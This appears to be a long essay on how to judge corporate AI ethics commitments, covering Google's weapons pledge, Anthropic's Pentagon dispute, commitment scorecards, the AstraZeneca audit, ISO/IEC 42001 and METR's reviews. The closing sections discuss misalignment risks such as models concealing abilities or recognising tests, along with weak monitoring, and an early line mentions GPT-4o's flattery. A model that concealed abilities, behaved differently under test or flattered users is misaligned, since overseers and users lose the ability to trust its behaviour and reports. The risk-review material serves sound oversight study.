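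The retirement was only partly a retrofit, because OpenAI regularly replaces old models and wanted to concentrate on new ones. But it also removed a product that the company had repeatedly tried to make less flattering. OpenAI retired it when removing it cost the company least, since few people were using it and its replacement had become more attractive. Character.AI, by contrast, ended open-ended chat for minors while many teenagers still depended on it.

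### The business case for responsible AI

A company's commercial interests and its principles coincide more often than one might expect from the GPT-4o episode. A speech-to-text product that makes twice as many errors for Black speakers is a worse product, and its maker can sell more by improving it. So when Kate tactfully promised to help engineers make a better product, what she said was often true.

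Business customers have their own reasons to want responsible AI. An employer that buys a biased hiring tool may itself face discrimination claims, so it has reason to ask for test results and to choose another supplier if the results are poor. In two of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, work on explaining AI decisions gained support within companies once customers asked for it. A customer's request is more persuasive than a general promise of future profit because a manager can see which sale depends on it.

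Regulation strengthens the business case for responsible-AI work. A company that already keeps records, tests its products and has someone in charge can adapt to a new law without rushed, expensive fixes. Practitioners often cite the prospect of regulation to get funding, which seems to work best in companies that already have a strong legal department. Across four surveys in the review, practitioners ranked privacy as their most important responsible-AI concern, probably because privacy law was already in force. Even laws that had not yet taken effect gave staff something definite to cite.

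A fault in one product can also make customers lose trust in all of a company's products. A fine for a biased hiring tool may be small compared with the contracts the provider loses when other customers start to wonder what else it has failed to test. A company that ignores those losses when deciding what to repair will repair too little even for its own financial interest. Zimmer and colleagues (2022), whose work is among the 161 studies, argue that companies should make the long-term financial value of responsible AI a core part of their strategy.

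The business case is also more likely than an appeal to conscience to survive a reorganisation, a new chief executive or the departure of the one person who cared. Dave might have stayed if reporting a fault had been a routine part of protecting the company's revenue.

### Where profit stops being a good guide

Commercial incentives best support responsible-AI work when the person a product harms is also the customer, or someone the customer has to answer to, but many of the people harmed are neither. For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) surveyed 130 people who work on AI, and interviewed 10 of them, about whom their companies consult when developing a system. Companies involved typical users more often than any other outside group, at 58%. While 32% of respondents said their system affected people who did not use it, only 11% involved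 such people. Similarly, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% involved the public. Companies were not significantly more likely to consult either group when they expected the system to affect it.

Survey respondents gave mostly commercial reasons for consulting people. They wanted to understand what users needed, make the product easier to use and meet customers' expectations. Only 11% said they did it to give those affected by the system some say, whereas 26 of the 29 public bodies and other organisations whose guidance Kallina and colleagues analysed gave this kind of reason. One interviewee had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that managers would "do a bit" if the matter threatened to bring bad press and hurt the company's numbers. Most survey respondents came from a paid online panel, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry,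 but there is a large gap between the people the systems affected and the people companies consulted.

In research on ethics staff, Metcalf and colleagues (2019) and Mittal and colleagues (2024) describe organisations that adopted fairness or transparency tools largely for publicity and did little about the underlying harm. Hadley and colleagues (2024) found companies that followed ethical practices only when these suited the business. Deng and colleagues conclude from such studies that arguments based on profit risk turning responsible-AI work into branding, which at worst becomes ethics washing. They report that many practitioners thought these arguments produced superficial compliance more often than real change.

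The evidence shows that selective compliance happens, but not how much of it the business case causes. Managers who respond only to profit might have done nothing if staff had appealed to their conscience, and a repair helps people just as much when a company makes it for selfish reasons. But a company that relies on the business case can leave out repairs that conflict with its financial interests. For example, a health system that mainly wanted to save money had a reason to prefer the biased risk model to one trained on illness.

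Staff can reasonably make a business case for a repair when it is true, as long as the company doesn't require one for every repair. A company can instead decide in advance that certain failures will stop a product regardless of what it earns. At a workshop held by Rakova and colleagues, several groups recommended letting people at different levels of a company veto an AI system, without other considerations overriding them. OpenAI's promise to let behavioural problems block a launch is a limited version of this. As worded, it applies to new releases, so it would not have removed the flattering March version of GPT-4o, which people were already using.

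## Telling a real commitment from a symbolic one

Suppose the provider of the hypothetical hiring tool promised two years ago that its AI would be fair, and the tool's impact ratio is still 0.70. The provider may never have meant to change anything, or it may have tried and failed. It may still be working on the problem, or it may have put the promise in a policy document that the product team never reads. An employer deciding whether to renew its contract would want to know which of these is true.

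### Ethics washing and what resembles it

According to *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021), companies engage in ethics washing to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation that would require real concessions. The provider's promise is ethics washing only if its managers made it to please customers or keep regulators away, with no plan to spend money on keeping it.

A provider that tried to fix a problem and failed should have internal evidence of the attempt. If it retrained the model on more varied data and the ratio hardly moved, for example, it has test results from before and after. A provider that is merely slow should have a budget, a person in charge and a deadline. The deadline matters most, because without one a company can say indefinitely that it is working on the problem.

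Decoupling means that an organisation has a formal policy with no link to its daily work. In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described how organisations adopt the structures that outsiders expect of them, then carry on much as before. The hiring tool's provider could have a fairness policy, a committee and annual training while its engineers still choose models by accuracy and delivery date. This can happen even when everyone is sincere. The director who told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team may have been describing decoupling without knowing it.

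Decoupling is easier to establish than ethics washing because it does not depend on anyone's motives. Someone with access to the engineers can ask what they last did because of the policy.

### Why published principles are weak evidence

The argument for distrusting published principles is that companies gain from appearing ethical, publishing a principle is much easier than keeping it, and outsiders usually can't check whether a company has kept it. A company therefore has reason to publish principles whether or not it means to follow them, so publishing them is weak evidence of how it behaves.

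Google announced its AI principles after thousands of employees had signed a petition against Project Maven and dozens had resigned (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). A company in that position benefits as soon as it publishes principles, long before anyone can know whether it will follow them.

Outsiders can check some commitments. Anyone with an account could test which gender labels a facial-analysis service returned, as the Colorado researchers did. Promises about which customers a company will serve, or what those customers may do with the product, are much harder to check, especially if the customers' work is secret.

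A small calculation, with invented figures, shows how weak the evidence can be. Suppose 90% of companies that intend to keep a fairness promise publish principles, and so do 80% of companies that don't. An employer that gave a provider an even chance of being serious should then put the chance only slightly higher after reading its principles:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53

Suppose the employer learns instead that the provider once suspended a profitable product after it failed a fairness test, and that 30% of serious companies have done this but only 3% of the others. Starting again from 50%, the probability that the provider is serious rises to 91%. An expensive action is better evidence than a statement because fewer companies would take it for show.

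In the example, publishing its principles still counted slightly in the company's favour, so this argument does not support the more cynical view that a company with principles is probably insincere.

### Bietti's reply and the uses of a public promise

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2022) accepts that ethics washing is on the rise but objects to critics who respond with "ethics bashing", which is treating ethics and moral philosophy as trivial because companies have misused them. She argues that moral philosophy is a way of examining choices, including the choice between self-regulation and law, and that it does not favour self-regulation.

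Her reply defends moral reasoning more than it defends any company's list of principles. But it exposes a problem for the critics, because accusing a company of ethics washing means making a moral claim about how the company ought to behave, and they need ethics to defend that claim.

Even an insincere promise can be useful to other people. Staff can quote it to a manager who would rather not hear about a fault, and customers can ask for it to be written into their contracts. When Character.AI put its user data up for sale, the attorneys general could point to its earlier promise never to sell such data, and the final terms excluded minors' accounts. Their objection may not have been the only reason for that exclusion, but it would have been weaker without the promise.

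The leverage a promise gives depends on its wording and on who can use it. A promise to "strive" for fairness gives a court very little to enforce. Employees who threaten to leave have more influence when they are hard to replace, and a customer has more when it can buy elsewhere.

### Four tests of a commitment

An outsider who can't tell what a company intends can still ask how tightly a commitment binds it:

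1. Is it specific enough to break?
2. Has it ever stopped or changed a product?
3. Who can enforce it?
4. Can the company withdraw it quietly?

A promise to keep the hiring tool's impact ratio at 0.80 or above is specific enough that a breach would be clear. If the company has already lost a sale by keeping the promise, that is good evidence that the commitment is real, though a new commitment may be real and not have faced a difficult case yet. Managers can drop a promise that only they can enforce, but a customer can hold the company to one in a contract. A contract is also harder to change than a web page, which the company can edit alone, because changes to a contract usually require the other party's consent.

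None of this shows whether a company is sincere. But if a cynical provider signed a contract with a penalty for missing 0.80, applicants would be about as well protected as if the provider were sincere.

### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google promised in 2018 not to design or deploy weapons, or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people. It also ruled out surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". It said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

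Google's promise on weapons was fairly specific. Peter Asaro, a media scholar who had helped write an academics' letter against Google's military work, called it "really strong", according to Stanford CIS's *Google just released a set of ethical principles*. He thought the surveillance promise was too loose, because standards vary around the world and Google had not said whose it would follow. The weapons promise also left a gap, since software that analyses drone footage can help someone choose a target without having injury as its principal purpose.

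It is hard to find a product that Google's pledge stopped. Staff pressure led Google both to give up Project Maven and to make the pledge. Giving up Maven was also a small sacrifice, since the contract was worth a few million dollars. Fortune (2026) reported that the staff revolt left Google wary of any project for the US defence industry, so the pledge may have discouraged bids that the public never heard about.

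Nobody outside Google could enforce the pledge, and Google had left itself free to change it. A later copy, Google's *AI Principles*, ends the list of forbidden applications with a sentence that was not in the original announcement: "As our experience in this space deepens, this list may evolve."

When Love, Solon and Alba asked Google about the removal of the list in February 2025, a spokesperson sent them a blog post published on the day of the change (*Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, 2025). In that post, *Responsible AI*, Google announced that it was updating its principles around three themes: bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress. Google did not mention weapons or surveillance in the post, or say that it had dropped any promise.

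Google justified the update by saying that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, that governments and standards bodies had published their own frameworks, and that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI. It promised to stay consistent with international law and human rights and to weigh whether benefits "substantially outweigh" risks. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called the new reference to human rights almost meaningless. That judgment is harsh, but a promise to weigh benefits against risks is much harder to break than a promise not to build weapons.

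Changing a principle can be better than breaking it. A company that believes democracies need its help with defence should say so, and Google more or less did. But Google's change also shows how a company can close the gap between its principles and its practice by changing only the principles.

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI models for classified work and for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*, which cited a report by The Information. About 600 employees had signed a letter against such a deal. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reported that a Google spokesperson repeated the company's view that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But legal experts said the contract's safety clauses were not legally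 binding, according to The Decoder, and Google had reportedly agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request.

Staff had much less influence this time. Google gave way in 2018, after about 4,000 employees had signed the petition, but it did not in 2026, although some researchers left. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes trying to stop the deal from inside the company and writes that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, insisted that the AI principles "haven't changed". In October, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, had resigned over the company's military contracts. The written pledge might have helped the protesters, but Google had removed it 14 months before signing the deal.

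In February 2026, a year after dropping the pledge, Google withdrew from a Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms. It cited a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg indicated that the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web. Google evidently still turned down some weapons work without a public promise to do so. But because it gave a different reason in public, outsiders can't rely on it to do the same next time.

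### Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also concerned weapons and surveillance, but the company's limits were in the terms of use for a system already deployed. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its AI model, Claude, since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms allowed some uses that many people would find alarming, including offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

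In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

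The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how to fight, within the law, and that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael warned in a memorandum that the company might disable or alter Claude during a war. He also complained that Anthropic had proposed that commanders call it for permission if they needed an exception, had used the press against the Pentagon during the negotiations, and had questioned the use of Claude in one operation.

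Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allowed forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He said the company had never objected to any particular military operation, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon's point about democratic control is serious, because voters can't remove a company's executives, however good their judgement is. But it is a better argument for buying from someone else than for declaring a supplier a security threat.

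### The conflicting court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On 27 August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no proper chance to respond, and had exceeded its authority under the 2010 law that allows the Secretary to exclude risky suppliers. By then the government had backed away from its claim about a back door. Nobody disputed that Anthropic could not reach, alter or shut down Claude once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. The court also noted that, the day after the designation, Michael had written to Amodei about a possible contract, "I think we are very close here".

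On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled the other way, two to one, on the designation under a 2018 procurement law. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in continued use of Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It treated weighing the risks of a new technology as the Secretary's job. At the hearing in May, the same two judges had stressed that AI models are unpredictable, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

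Unpredictability can't fully explain the designation, because the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models. The remaining question was whether the Pentagon trusted the company. The appeals court's majority was willing to leave that judgement largely to the Secretary, but the California court was not.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to it. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed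 rulings that favoured the executive branch.

Anthropic's two limits do well on most of the tests. They named particular uses, and keeping them put a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million at risk. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. After refusing publicly, Anthropic could hardly drop the limits quietly. But it had given up most of its other restrictions during the negotiations, so these two commitments proved firm and several others did not.

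The limits were hard to enforce because they were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to stop it, so the Pentagon could have broken the terms without the company knowing.

A genuine commitment can also have little effect. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI, xAI and Google all accepted terms allowing any lawful use. If the Pentagon respected the contract, Anthropic's refusal kept its own model out of the uses it objected to, but it did not stop the Pentagon from using other companies' models for them. The dispute also gives other suppliers a reason to avoid specific promises, since a customer as powerful as the Pentagon may punish a company for keeping one.

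### Scoring promises to the White House

Case studies of two famous companies are weak evidence about the rest of the industry. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that signed eight commitments on AI with the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using the commitments' own words, and looked for evidence in documents the companies published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions (76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

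The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%.

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Half of the companies make neither and mostly got the points anyway |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | Every company described what its model could do |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams |
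| Share information on risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| Test models by trying to make them misbehave | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every listed risk |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company showed that it helped citizens understand the technology |
| Reward outsiders for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
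| Protect model weights from theft | 23% | Ten companies scored zero |

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The average score for protecting them is 17% in the paper's abstract, with 11 companies at zero, but 23% in the detailed results, with ten at zero. Palantir accounts for both differences, because it has a zero in the abstract and full marks in the detailed results. One company can move the average this much, so small differences between scores probably mean little.

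The companies did best at describing what their models could do, which also helps sell them. They did worse on how much power they give their safety staff, a problem ethics workers have described in interviews for years. Some credits were generous. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

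Wang and colleagues blame much of the uncertainty on how the commitments were written and set up. The White House did not define what would count as protecting children or empowering a safety team, gave companies in different businesses the same list, and created no way to monitor compliance. The researchers recommend more precise commitments, tailored to each company's role, with a public report about six months after signing.

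### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model that other companies can build products on. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored developers of these models three times on what they disclose, using 100 indicators. For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies. They asked companies to report on their own practices and compiled the information themselves for six that did not. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023.

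The drop overstates how much companies changed, because the team had rewritten the indicators and added several companies, including xAI, which shared the lowest score of 14 with Midjourney. But Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37, and some companies did withdraw information. For example, AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

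IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, so a company can evidently stay in business while disclosing far more than most do. The top three companies sell mainly to other businesses, which fits the observation that business customers ask for evidence. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one.

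For systems already in use, the most important gap is that companies disclosed very little about how people used their models or what effects this had. They published many test results, but often without enough detail for anyone else to repeat the tests.

### What scores based on documents leave out

Both studies measure what companies disclose, which is only loosely related to what they do. A zero may mean that a company did nothing or that it didn't disclose what it did, sometimes for a good reason such as security. A high score may partly reflect the effort a company put into its reporting. In the transparency index, companies that prepared their own reports and discussed them at length with the researchers scored considerably higher.

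Scores also can't show whether a commitment changed what a company did. In the White House study, the seven companies that signed first averaged 69% and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, some companies mainly promised to continue what they were doing.

A score also covers only the promises on the list. Google scored 77% on evidence up to 31 December 2024. Five weeks later it deleted its pledge on weapons and surveillance, but that pledge was not among the eight commitments, so deleting it would not have changed the score even with a later cut-off date.

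This method can barely detect decoupling. The hiring tool's provider could publish its fairness policy, its test method and even the ratio of 0.70, and score highly for transparency while its engineers ignored all three. A competitor that had repaired its tool but published nothing would score zero. Telling the two apart requires testing their products or, as in a process audit, examining their internal records.

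## Auditing a company's processes against its own principles

A process audit reviews an organisation's rules, records and decisions but does not test the AI system itself. The auditor reads the company's policy, asks staff how they apply it and looks for records that support their answers. At the provider of the hypothetical hiring tool, an auditor could find out whether anyone calculates the impact ratio, who sees the result, and what they did when it was 0.70. Some laws now require audits, but many companies commission them voluntarily and ask the auditor to judge the company against its own principles.

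### What a process audit can verify

The hiring tool's provider might make several claims about fairness. An auditor with access only to the provider's documents and staff could check some of these claims much better than others.

| The provider's claim | What the auditor can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| We test the tool for bias every six months | Whether dated test reports exist and what method they describe | Whether the results are right |
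| A manager can suspend the tool | Whether the manager has that power in writing and has ever used it | Whether the manager would use it against an important customer's wishes |
| The impact ratio is at least 0.80 | Whether an internal report gives that figure | The actual ratio |
| The tool treats applicants fairly | How the provider defines fairness and who checks it | What happens to applicants |

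Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, conclude that process audits can verify claims about how a company manages quality. They add that such audits are "fundamentally unable" to verify claims about the effects that self-learning AI systems may have over time.

Within that limit, a process audit is a good way to detect decoupling, since an auditor inside the company can ask an engineer what they last did because of the fairness policy.

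### How an audit proceeds

The auditor needs a baseline, which is a set of requirements to judge the company against. Each requirement must be something staff either did or didn't do, such as testing the tool before each release. The company usually writes the requirements itself, so it can choose ones it already meets.

The scope determines which departments and systems the requirements cover. If the provider counts only machine learning as AI, the auditor may never look at a simple rule that rejects anyone with a two-year gap in employment, even though that rule could hurt group B more than the model does.

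Auditors can rarely examine every project closely, so they select a few, and how they select them greatly affects their chance of finding violations. Suppose a company has 40 AI projects and four of them break its rules. An auditor who picks five at random has a 43% chance of including at least one of the four. Picking 10 raises the chance to 70%. If managers propose the projects, the chance could be close to zero even when nobody means to mislead the auditor, because people tend to nominate work they are proud of.

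For each project, the auditor collects documents and interviews the people involved. If the provider's policy requires a fairness test before every release, the auditor can ask for the last three test reports and compare their dates with the release dates. If a report was written two days after a release, the test could not have stopped that release. The auditor can then ask the engineers, preferably without their manager present, whether a bad result has ever delayed a release.

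The auditor writes up each failure with the evidence for it and a judgement of how serious it is. Managers respond with a planned correction, the person responsible for it and a deadline. Someone has to check after the deadline that the correction was made, because without that check the company has only promised to make it.

### AstraZeneca's audit of 2021

One of the fullest published accounts of such an audit concerns AstraZeneca, a pharmaceutical company with more than 76,000 employees. It used AI to look for new drugs, analyse medical images and sort reports of side effects. In November 2020 its board published principles stating that the company's use of data and AI should be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and human-centric and socially beneficial.

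AstraZeneca then wrote a compliance document that turned each principle into more practical statements. Under fairness, for example, the company said it would "endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets" and treat people equitably in the design, process and outcomes of its systems. This commitment gave an auditor more to ask about than the word "fair", but it included no measure or pass mark. The company also produced an online playbook for developers, set up a board to review high-risk uses and started an internal advice service. Each business area could design its own AI governance as long as it followed the principles.

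An outside professional services firm, whose name is confidential, audited AstraZeneca in the last quarter of 2021. The auditors examined the company's overall governance and then looked more closely at selected projects that built or used AI. They reviewed documents and interviewed managers and developers, mostly asking open questions about how and why a team had built a system. AstraZeneca's internal audit department coordinated the work, and the results were for the company's own decision-makers.

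The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, a little more than one person's working year. The programme around it took far more staff time. About four full-time staff coordinated AI governance during 2020 and 2021, and senior leaders and other employees also contributed time. Writing the principles took more than six months, and introducing them across the business took another year.

Mökander and Floridi followed these events for 12 months. They joined weekly meetings, including those between employees and the auditors, read working documents and interviewed 18 people for an hour or two each, some of them several times. All the meetings were online because of the pandemic. The researchers took notes instead of recording so that people would feel comfortable.

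### What made the audit difficult

Staff disagreed about what counted as AI. The internal auditors worried that a narrow definition would let risks go unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would burden methods they had used safely for years. "We are not doing any AI projects," one manager objected, describing the team's work as large-scale analysis with standard statistics. AstraZeneca eventually stopped trying to define AI and gave examples instead. The rules covered an automated test that assigned patients to groups in a clinical trial, but not a routine statistical test during data analysis.

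*Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2022), a companion article on the same company, describes this as a trade-off between how precise a definition is, how easy it is to apply and how many cases it fits. AstraZeneca's list was easy to apply but did not provide a basis for a complete inventory of the company's AI systems, so the auditors depended on the business to identify and select projects for close study. They therefore could not treat the projects they saw as typical of the rest, although Mökander and Floridi do not suggest that anyone hid a bad project.

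Business areas also understood risk differently. People in research and development often worked with patients' data and thought first of harm to patients, especially breaches of privacy. People in the commercial division tended to think of financial or contractual risk. Since AstraZeneca required more oversight for riskier systems, two departments could in good faith rate similar systems differently, and those systems would then receive different amounts of oversight.

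Suppliers were a further problem. The compliance document called for inclusive datasets, so the auditors asked how teams had collected and cleaned their training data. For systems from outside vendors, neither AstraZeneca nor the auditors could get a full answer. One participant, who had asked a partner for the data without success, told the auditors, "You will have to ask [the external partner]." Mökander and Floridi warn that if a company applies strict requirements only to its own systems, its teams may move sensitive projects to outside firms. They recommend adding ethical criteria to existing purchasing rules. That would work for new contracts, but a company can't easily impose new criteria on a supplier whose contract has years to run.

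Some parts of AstraZeneca still did not know about the compliance document when the audit took place, a year after the board published the principles. The finding is useful because it is specific and managers can correct it. Nobody could have discovered it by reading the company's website or testing its software.

### What the case can and cannot show

The auditors did not review code, datasets or model outputs in detail. Some employees found this odd. One, who had expected more than questions about basic assumptions and the completeness of documents, said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" Mökander and Floridi reply that auditors can learn a good deal from a system's design and purpose without examining its inner workings. But if a team had excellent documents and an unfair system, this audit would probably not have revealed the unfairness.

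The researchers say they did not try to identify or measure changes in how AstraZeneca's AI systems behaved either. They set out to describe the difficulties of auditing. Their evidence of benefit is about staff. The approaching audit led managers to discuss the principles with their teams and gave business areas a reason to set up procedures they could show the auditors. Several interviewees worried that preparing for the audit took too much attention, and one had to remind the team that the audit was not the reason for the work.

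AstraZeneca funded the doctoral studentship of the lead author, Jakob Mökander, which the article discloses along with the safeguards. The University of Oxford administered and paid the studentship, so no money passed directly from the company to Mökander. The researchers told participants that they would be constructively critical, and they compared what employees told them with other sources.

The companion article makes the relationship look closer. Three of its five authors worked for AstraZeneca, and the team says it "helped guide and coordinate" the introduction of AI governance. According to a footnote, the three employees drove the programme and the two academics observed it. The academics' account includes unflattering details, such as the missing inventory and the departments that had not heard of the rules, so it does not read like publicity. Still, people who had helped with the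 programme or depended on the company for access were not well placed to conclude that the exercise had not been worthwhile.

The academics' observations ended in the third quarter of 2022, and neither article reports a second audit. The articles therefore do not show whether AstraZeneca completed an inventory, obtained better information from suppliers or corrected any other problems the auditors found.

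### Audits at other companies

A broader study suggests that AstraZeneca's experience was fairly normal. In *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), Daniel Schiff, Stephanie Kelley and Javier Camacho Ibáñez drew on interviews with 34 people in seven countries about AI ethics auditing in the private sector. They found that these audits followed much the same stages as financial audits but tended to lack serious involvement of the people affected, a measure of success and reporting to outsiders.

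The last of these differs strikingly from practice in financial auditing, which exists largely so that investors can rely on a company's accounts. An AI ethics audit whose findings stay inside the company may help its managers, but a rejected job applicant or a prospective customer learns nothing from it.

Auditors also concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability, the principles that are easiest to treat as technical problems. They struggled with small budgets, a lack of data systems and unclear rules about what an audit should contain. The study relied on participants' own accounts of their work. People who make a living from audits have some reason to speak well of them, so their report that audits seldom measure success is more believable.

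### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means

Some of the uncertainty about rules has eased since those interviews. In December 2023 the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation manages its use or development of AI. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, set objectives, assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must state which ones it applies and explain why it leaves out the others.

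A company can hire an independent certification body to check that it meets the standard. The auditors normally review the company's documents first, then check whether staff follow them. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. These repeat checks address a weakness of one-off audits such as AstraZeneca's. In July 2025 a further standard, ISO/IEC 42006, set out what certification bodies must be able to do.

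The certificate confirms that the management system meets the standard within a stated scope, which may be a single product or department. It does not show that any AI system is fair, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum score for fairness. The hiring tool's provider could in principle qualify with an impact ratio of 0.70 if it had measured and recorded the ratio, assessed the risk and followed its own procedure for dealing with it. An employer should therefore ask for the impact ratio as well as the certificate's scope.

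No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare the AI products of certified and uncertified companies, or the same company's products before and after certification. Certification may well improve record-keeping, since a company can lose its certificate if it has no records to show. It is still unclear whether companies treat customers or the public any better as a result.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

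Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025. It also publishes reports in which it argues that its AI models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and it has allowed outside review of that argument by METR, a research organisation that studies the abilities and risks of advanced AI.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a long section on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The section covers use inside the company as well as by customers, because Anthropic's own staff rely on its models. It divides the argument into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. Anthropic also lists reasons why it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often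 than it believes. Because the claims are separate, a reviewer can dispute one without rejecting the whole report.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". The review is similar to a process audit because they judged the company's account of its tests and safeguards instead of running new tests.

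Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. They based this view mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement is likely to hold for only a short time, because Anthropic keeps building more capable models.

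The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public report would therefore have overestimated the quality of the monitoring, with no way to know it.

Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. This is to the company's credit, but veto rights make outside reviews as a group weaker evidence, because readers may never learn about the ones that companies blocked.

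### More access for the reviewer, less evidence for the public

METR's reviews of Anthropic began a year earlier, and some show how much an outsider can find by reading a company's reasoning closely. Anthropic shared an unredacted draft with METR for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and did so again for the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) in March.

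In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, wording and limited choice of answers, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports of anyone using it to automate a whole field of research.

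The audit succeeded in that METR found errors, recommended better surveys and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. It also showed that a company can reach a reasonable conclusion from poor evidence. A reviewer who checked only whether the conclusion was right would have missed the poor evidence, a problem that could matter much more for a later model.

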